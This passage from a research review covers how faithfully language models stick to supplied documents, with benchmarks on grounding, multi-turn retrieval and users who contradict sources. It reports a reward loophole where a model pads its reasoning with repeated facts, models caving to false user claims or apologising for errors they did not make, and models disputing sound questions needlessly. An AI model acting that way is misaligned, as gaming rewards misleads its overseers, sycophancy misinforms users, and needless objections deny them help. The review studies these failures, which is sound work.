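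This version of FaithRL uses an automatic checker to reward each supported sentence and penalise each unsupported one, provided the final answer is correct. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the system also cuts the reasoning just before that sentence and has the model continue from there. The original and new reasoning share a beginning, so the difference in their rewards points to the part that went wrong.

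A model rewarded for supported sentences can raise its score by padding its reasoning with facts from the document. The researchers closed this loophole by penalizing sentences that repeat earlier ones. Control tokens carry a similar risk, because a model could satisfy the measure by copying.

Across five datasets, the average share of faithful answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 66.2% to 77.3% with ordinary GRPO and to 79.8% with FaithRL. Accuracy, measured by word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 44.9 to 38.7 with GRPO but rose to 62.3 with FaithRL. For Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary GRPO lowered the share of faithful answers from 90.1% to 81.8%, while FaithRL raised it to 91.5%.

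Every question in these tests came with a document that contained the evidence, so the tests don't show whether rewarding supported sentences also teaches a model to abstain when the evidence is missing.

### Longer answers and the leading models

The commercial models missing from PFaithBench appear in FACTS Grounding v2, which tests long answers and is one of four benchmarks in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). People wrote requests for summaries, explanations and other texts about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and each prompt limits the model to information in the document.

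Language models judge the responses in two steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each decide whether the response is grounded. One unsupported claim is enough to fail it. The basic score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.
2. The same two models decide whether the response properly addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate even if every claim is grounded.

The second step prevents a model from scoring well by being vague. A model asked why a company's revenue fell could reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document would support that sentence, but the user would learn nothing from it.

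The table shows scores from December 2025, alongside scores for answering factual questions from memory. Newer models have since replaced these.

| Model | Grounding | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
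| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

There is no simple trade-off between memory and grounding. Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the memory test but lower on grounding, perhaps because a model that knows more adds more facts from memory, as the leakage results suggest. But GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-5 on both tests.

A good score on FACTS Grounding doesn't show that a model would do well on PFaithBench. Its documents always contain the information needed to answer the request, so a model never gets credit for abstaining. FACTS Grounding is stricter in another way, because a single unsupported claim fails the whole response, and a long response has many places where one could appear.

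The first version of the benchmark used three judges from different companies because a judge may favour models from its own family (Google DeepMind, 2024). Version 2 uses two judges, which rank second and third for grounding in the table of results. Their ranks could reflect bias, or good judges may also be good at the task. Sharing a company with a judge doesn't guarantee a high score, since o3 also comes from OpenAI and doesn't score highly.

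Cheng and colleagues checked the judges against human ratings of 320 responses. Their published figures imply that people rated 252 of these as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 75 as ungrounded, and people agreed on 33 of them, while GPT-5 marked 115 and people agreed on 46. More than half of the responses that each judge failed were therefore grounded according to people, and each judge also passed some that people had rated as ungrounded. Averaging the two judges' results would put the share of grounded responses in this sample at 70%, compared with 79% in the human ratings.

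## Long conversations and users who contradict the source

Most tests so far ask a model one question about one document. In a conversation, the direct input grows with every turn and can include claims, such as a user's guess or an earlier answer by the model. The model may then answer from these claims instead of the document. People also shorten references to things they have already mentioned, which makes it harder to search for text that answers their later questions. A wrong answer late in a conversation may therefore come from a failed search and not from neglect of the document.

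### Conversations built around their passages

In *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) had annotators talk to a working retrieval system. After each question, the annotator checked the retrieved passages, looked for better ones, and edited the system's answer to fit them. The dialogue datasets of 2018 and 2019 had no such check. Annotators edited 92% of the answers. The benchmark's 110 conversations average 7.7 question-and-answer turns and draw on Wikipedia, financial advice posts, government websites and technical documentation.

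The share of relevant passages that the best search system placed in its top five fell from 89% for first questions to 47% for later ones. Searching with the whole conversation tended to return the same passages repeatedly. Having a language model rewrite the latest question worked better. After a question about Apple's chief executive, for example, "its address?" became "What is the address of Apple Inc?" The 47% was measured with this rewriting.

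*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up benchmark, concentrates on difficult turns. Its 666 new conversations average eight turns and add banking and telecommunications to the subjects. The researchers picked one turn from each conversation and gave the model everything up to that turn's question. Many of the chosen questions have no answer in the passages, are ambiguous, or make sense only with the earlier turns. In others, the user misunderstands or disputes the previous answer.

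Each model answered in two settings. In the first, it received up to ten passages that annotators had marked as relevant, or none if the question was unanswerable. In the second, it received the top five passages from the search system. The table shows some of the scores, which range from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score comes from a language model that checks the answer against the passages, and the quality score comes from language models that compare the answer with the reference answer.

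| Answers | Faithfulness, given passages | Faithfulness, retrieved | Quality, given passages | Quality, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, edited by people | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Mistral Large, 675 billion | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
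| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The reference answers are bound to do well on quality, since the judges score quality by comparison with those same answers. Faithfulness is the fairer comparison. On that measure, the best model scored 20 points below the reference answers even with the right passages in its prompt, so failed retrieval can't explain the gap.

Neglect also doesn't fully explain the score, which mixes unsupported claims with over-answering and over-abstention. A response gets 0 for abstaining when the passages contain the answer or for answering when they don't, and 1 for a justified abstention.

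The reference answers were worded the same in both settings, but their faithfulness fell from 0.85 to 0.69 because the retrieved passages often lacked the support that the annotators had found. The models' faithfulness fell by only one to six points, presumably because they wrote new answers from whatever passages they received.

Human raters saw a smaller gap on the original MTRAG. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the reference answers 3.8 for faithfulness and the answers from GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model 3.5 each. All three scored 3.9 or 4.0 for naturalness.

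Some recent models, including GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3, often abstained on unanswerable questions and handled them much better than the models of 2025 had. But the test with given passages is easy, as Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026) point out in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, their account of winning a competition based on these benchmarks. All 97 unanswerable questions in the competition came without passages, so the team's system got a perfect score on them by returning a fixed refusal whenever passages were missing. Even so, a seven-billion-parameter model that the team tested on its own abstained on only 54% of the questions without passages. PFaithBench, which removes only the answer from a relevant document, is a much harder test.

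### Answering a question the user did not finish

Underspecified questions caused more trouble. In one conversation, the user asks about a fast food chain in the United States without making clear which one. If the passages cover two or three possibilities, a good reply gives a short answer for each and asks which the user meant. If there are too many to list, it only asks. The prompt told the models to ask for clarification in such cases, but Rosenthal and colleagues found that the models usually picked one plausible reading and answered that.

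A faithfulness judge would pass an answer of this kind even if every claim came from a passage about the wrong restaurant chain, because the claims are still grounded in the document. The model has used the document but overlooked that it wasn't clear from the user's question which passage applied. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore scored these cases with a separate judge that checks only whether the reply asks the user for the missing information.

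Selecting answers for faithfulness can fail when a question is underspecified. In the winning system, by Bondarenko and colleagues, seven models answered each question and GPT-4o-mini chose the answer that the passages supported best. On a combined measure, the system scored 0.79 on answerable questions but 0.37 on underspecified ones. One of the seven models, GLM-4.6, did slightly better on the underspecified questions by itself, at 0.38, because GPT-4o-mini sometimes preferred a confident answer to a request for clarification. GLM-4.6 had scored 0.34 when its prompt described suitable replies without giving examples, and adding four examples raised its score to 0.38.

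### One question spread over several turns

MTRAG-UN can't be used to measure how much harm the conversation itself does, because its questions have no single-turn version. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) compared single-turn and conversational versions of 750 questions that require facts from more than one passage. One example is the question of when the *Real Housewives* series began in the largest city of the state where the radio station WEKL transmits. WEKL is in Georgia, so the answer is October 7, 2008, when the Atlanta series began.

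They presented every question in three forms:

- the original question
- a list of clues in a single message
- a conversation, in which a simulated user reveals one clue per turn

In the conversation about WEKL, the user first asks when a certain series started, then names *The Real Housewives*, adds that it is from the largest city of a state, and finally mentions the station.

Handa and Azad ran ten models with seven search methods, five times per question. They scored answers by word-level F1 and counted the best attempt in each conversation, which favours the conversations because they allow several attempts. Even so, when the search query contained all the user's messages so far, the average score fell from 43.6 for the original questions to 38.5 for the conversations, a relative loss of 11.7%. The loss was 16.3% when the query contained only the latest message.

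Results also became less predictable. The gap between good and bad runs on the same question grew from 13.4 points to 19.7, while the good runs got only 1.9 points worse. A user who gets one correct answer therefore has little basis for predicting whether the next attempt will be correct.

The clue list contains the same information as the conversation, so it separates the effect of rewording the question from the effect of spreading it over turns. The table shows the losses in F1 points, with gains as negative numbers, for five of the search methods and for no search.

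| Search method | Score, original question | Loss from rewording | Loss from turns | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| LightRAG | 36.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| None | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

BM25 matches the words of the query, and dense retrieval compares vectors. The other three methods search networks of names and facts extracted from the passages. HippoRAG and LightRAG first have a language model pick out the names or keywords in the query, so the phrasing around them matters less.

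Across all seven methods, rewording lowered scores by 5.8 points, and spreading the clues over several turns raised them by 0.6. Every turn triggers a new search, which can find passages that the clue list missed, and this hides some of the harm from the turns. Without any search, spreading the clues over turns lowered scores by another 1.5 points.

### Failed retrieval and neglect in the same conversation

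Handa and Azad call the two kinds of loss "lost in translation" and "lost in conversation". These don't exactly match failed retrieval and neglect, because rewording changes both what the search system receives and what the model reads. The retrieved passages show more clearly whether retrieval failed or the model neglected what it was given.

For BM25, much of the problem was failed retrieval. It found 45.6% of the supporting passages with the original question and 18.6% with the clue list. HippoRAG found slightly more of them during a conversation (65.0%) than with the original question (61.7%), yet its answers still got worse, so on average a shortage of evidence doesn't explain its loss.

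The researchers also compared pairs of runs, one with the original question and one with the conversation, in which the search had found every supporting passage both times. The score was 73.7 with the original question and 62.1 with the conversation, a drop of 11.6 points. All ten models scored lower with the conversation, by amounts ranging from 4.0 points for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to 19.0 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

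Such pairs made up 24.4% of the total, so they contributed 0.244 × 11.6 = 2.8 points to the average loss, which was about 5.0 points for the six search methods in this comparison. By this count, more than half of the loss came from pairs where retrieval had succeeded.

Neglect does not account for all of those 2.8 points. A conversation ends as soon as the model gives an exactly correct answer, so conversations that go wrong last longer and collect more passages. Selecting conversations with complete evidence therefore over-represents the unsuccessful ones.

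The other reason is that each prompt contains the conversation so far and the passages from the current search, but not those from earlier searches. In a sample conversation about WEKL, where the search used only the latest message, Llama 3.3 received passages on the New York and Atlanta series in the second turn. It mentioned both dates and gave New York's as its answer. By the fourth turn, it had a passage about the radio station but none about either series. It then gave the correct date, which was still in its earlier reply. If that reply had left out Atlanta, the system would have discarded evidence it had already found, which is a design fault rather than neglect by the model. Less evidence is lost this way when the query includes all the user's messages, because the final search finds most of the passages again. It retrieves 51.3% of the supporting passages, compared with 55.8% over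 the whole conversation.

A longer query can also make retrieval worse. *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (2026) found that earlier turns helped retrieval when a conversation stayed on one subject and hurt it when the subject changed. In Handa and Azad's conversations, all the clues concern a single question.

### Repeating what the user has already said

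Two fixes that need no training recovered some or all of the loss. In the first, called recap, a final message repeats all the clues and the model answers again. In the second, called snowball, each new message repeats every earlier clue. Handa and Azad tested both with three models, using only the latest message as the search query.

For the three search methods that first extract names or keywords, recap recovered 92% to 123% of the loss and snowball 94% to 117%. Recap gives the model an additional attempt, which may explain some of the recovery beyond 100%. For the other four methods, recap recovered 7% to 39%. Snowball recovered 38% to 49% for three of them but made the fourth, BM25, perform worse than it did in the plain conversation. Repeating the clues gives the model the whole question again, but a list of clues is still a poor query for a search method that depends on the wording.

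Snowball is the more practical of the two because a real system doesn't know which message will be the last. An assistant could restate the request internally before every search, so the user wouldn't have to repeat anything.

An earlier study suggests why repetition helps. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested other tasks, such as writing code, without retrieval, and found that performance fell by an average of 39% when the tasks were spread over several turns. Models that attempted an answer early did worse. The paper suggests this is because a premature answer contains wrong assumptions, which stay in the conversation and conflict with what the user adds later.

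*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users in that study were unusually passive, since they never corrected a wrong assumption. The objection also applies to Handa and Azad's simulated users, who only add the next clue. A person who had Atlanta in mind would probably have corrected the model when it gave the date for New York. The measured losses may therefore be larger than attentive users would experience, but they are relevant to anyone who doesn't notice the mistake.

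### Users who claim what the document denies

The users so far have been vague, but Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, had users make false claims about a place described in the document. The document was a short list of figures, computed from map and population data, for the area within walking distance of a point. For a neighbourhood on Chicago's West Side, it listed 7,128 residents and 119 shops and other places of interest, including four convenience stores but no supermarket.

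Each model had instructions to rely on the document first and never contradict it. The user first asked which food shops were in reach, then whether the area was short of fresh food. In the third question, the user praised the neighbourhood's easy access to supermarkets and asked whether it would suit someone who cooks a lot. In similar conversations, the user described a crowded central district of Paris as calm and low in density, and claimed that hardly anyone lived in a Hanoi district with 40,500 residents per square kilometre.

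Perez tested eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, some of them both with and without reasoning, and ran each one through every conversation ten times. A reply earned one point for using the document's evidence to reject the false claim, and half a point for hedging or for correcting the claim without that evidence, so the highest possible score across the three cities was 30. Gemma 4 scored 22.5 to 23, the Qwen3 models 10 to 20.5, the Llama 3 models 2 to 6.5 and the Gemma 3 models 1 to 4. Model family mattered more than size. The smallest Qwen3, with 1.7 billion parameters, outscored a Gemma 3 with 12 billion. Reasoning made the models at least 2.6 times slower and improved the scores of only some of them.

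Most of the failures in the Chicago conversations came after the model had read the document correctly. Llama 3.1 8B correctly reported in its first two answers that the document listed no supermarket, but in eight of ten runs its third answer accepted the user's claim that there were some. Gemma 3 12B also read the document accurately, then apologised in six of ten runs for a mistake it hadn't made.

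The models earned 65% of the possible points in Chicago, 43% in Paris and 14% in Hanoi. In Chicago, a model only has to notice that something is missing from a list, while in Hanoi it has to interpret a density figure. The user's claim about Hanoi is also half true, because the district is full of shops and tourists. Answers recalled from memory could also favour the document in Chicago, where the neighbourhood appears in research on poor access to fresh food, and the user in Hanoi, where the district is known for commerce.

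Perez never asked the third question without the user's claim, so the errors in Hanoi might have occurred anyway. The user also introduced the claim with phrases such as "with that in mind", which suggest that the model should take it as given. A model could accept the claim for the sake of the conversation, but it should still mention that the document contradicts it.

### How an early assumption survives

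Perez's users made their false claims at the end. An invented exchange with the same Chicago figures shows how a claim made at the start can last.

A user writes that they are about to rent a flat in the neighbourhood, are glad it has supermarkets within walking distance, and want to know how many people live there. The model has the document and correctly answers from it that there are 7,128 residents. It doesn't address the remark about supermarkets because the question wasn't about them.

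The user next asks what smaller food shops there are, and the model correctly lists the four convenience stores. The user then asks whether they can do their weekly shopping without a car. The model says yes, because the supermarkets are an easy walk away and the convenience stores will have anything the user forgets.

The convenience stores in that last answer come from the document, while the supermarkets come from the user's first message. Someone checking the first two replies would find nothing wrong.

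Two changes would show what decided the answer. First, the experimenter replaces the document with one that lists two supermarkets. If the model still recommends doing without a car, the lack of supermarkets in the original made no difference. Second, the experimenter restores the original document and deletes the user's opening remark. If the model now advises keeping the car, the remark was responsible. Replacing the document alone would reveal the neglect but not its cause, because the answer could also have rested on an assumption that any city neighbourhood has a supermarket.

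### Do models simply favour the user?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers often attribute it to training on human ratings that reward agreement, and Perez's results seem to fit that explanation. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that this explanation gives the user too large a role.

In one experiment, researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added one sentence supporting a wrong option. The sentence attributed that option to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 all adopted wrong answers from other sources as well as from the user, and did so far more often when the source seemed credible. A user's bare opinion swayed the models more than an unnamed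 third party's.

In the most direct test, the user supported one wrong option and a source presented as reliable supported another. When the models changed their answer, they more often sided with the source. In some runs, the researchers also told the models that only a private grader would see the reply, not the user. The models still adopted the user's mistake about as often, which is hard to explain if they were agreeing to please the user.

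These results suggest that a model weighs any claim in its prompt by how well supported it appears, but gives unsupported opinions too much weight. They count against the view that models favour whatever the user says.

These results don't show that a model will follow a document over a user who contradicts it. The "source" was a single sentence, such as one reporting that a standard textbook gives a certain option as the answer, and it named its answer as plainly as the user did. Perez's documents never state that there are no supermarkets, so the model has to infer that, while it can simply repeat the user's claim. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that for short factual questions, the answer a user names has almost all of the influence, and the user's expressed disagreement has very little. A document that only implies its answer may therefore have less influence. The two studies also used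 very different models, so part of the contrast may reflect the greater ability of the larger ones.

### The cost of making a model resist

If agreeing with users and learning from sources are related, suppressing one could weaken the other. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer when it came from the user and when it came from a reliable source. In half the cases, the suggested answer was correct and the model's first answer was wrong.

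| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 has a much better result in the first column, but it also rejected most suggestions from reliable sources (second column). Prompts that warned a model against agreeing with the user also reduced its agreement with the source, and the two reductions were strongly correlated (0.87 for the four models).

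An experiment on two smaller models suggests that giving in to users and accepting correct answers from reliable sources have a shared cause. Researchers set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported giving in to the user. The models then gave in less often, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from experts and reference works. Their general abilities hardly changed. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same.

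The models in the behavioural tests could reply only with the letter of an option, which may exaggerate the link between giving in to a user and correcting a real mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the two look like a single tendency when a model can't finish its reasoning. When models could reply in full, the two became distinguishable, and correction became the larger effect.

Telling a model to challenge false assumptions doesn't solve the problem either. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this on questions asked without a document. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 disputed 74% of the false assumptions, but it also found fault with 57% of the questions that had nothing wrong with them. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the figures were 76% and 78%.

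A more selective version used a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the classifier rated most suspect. Llama then disputed 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions. With a document in the prompt, a model could check the user's assumption against the text, but these experiments didn't test that.
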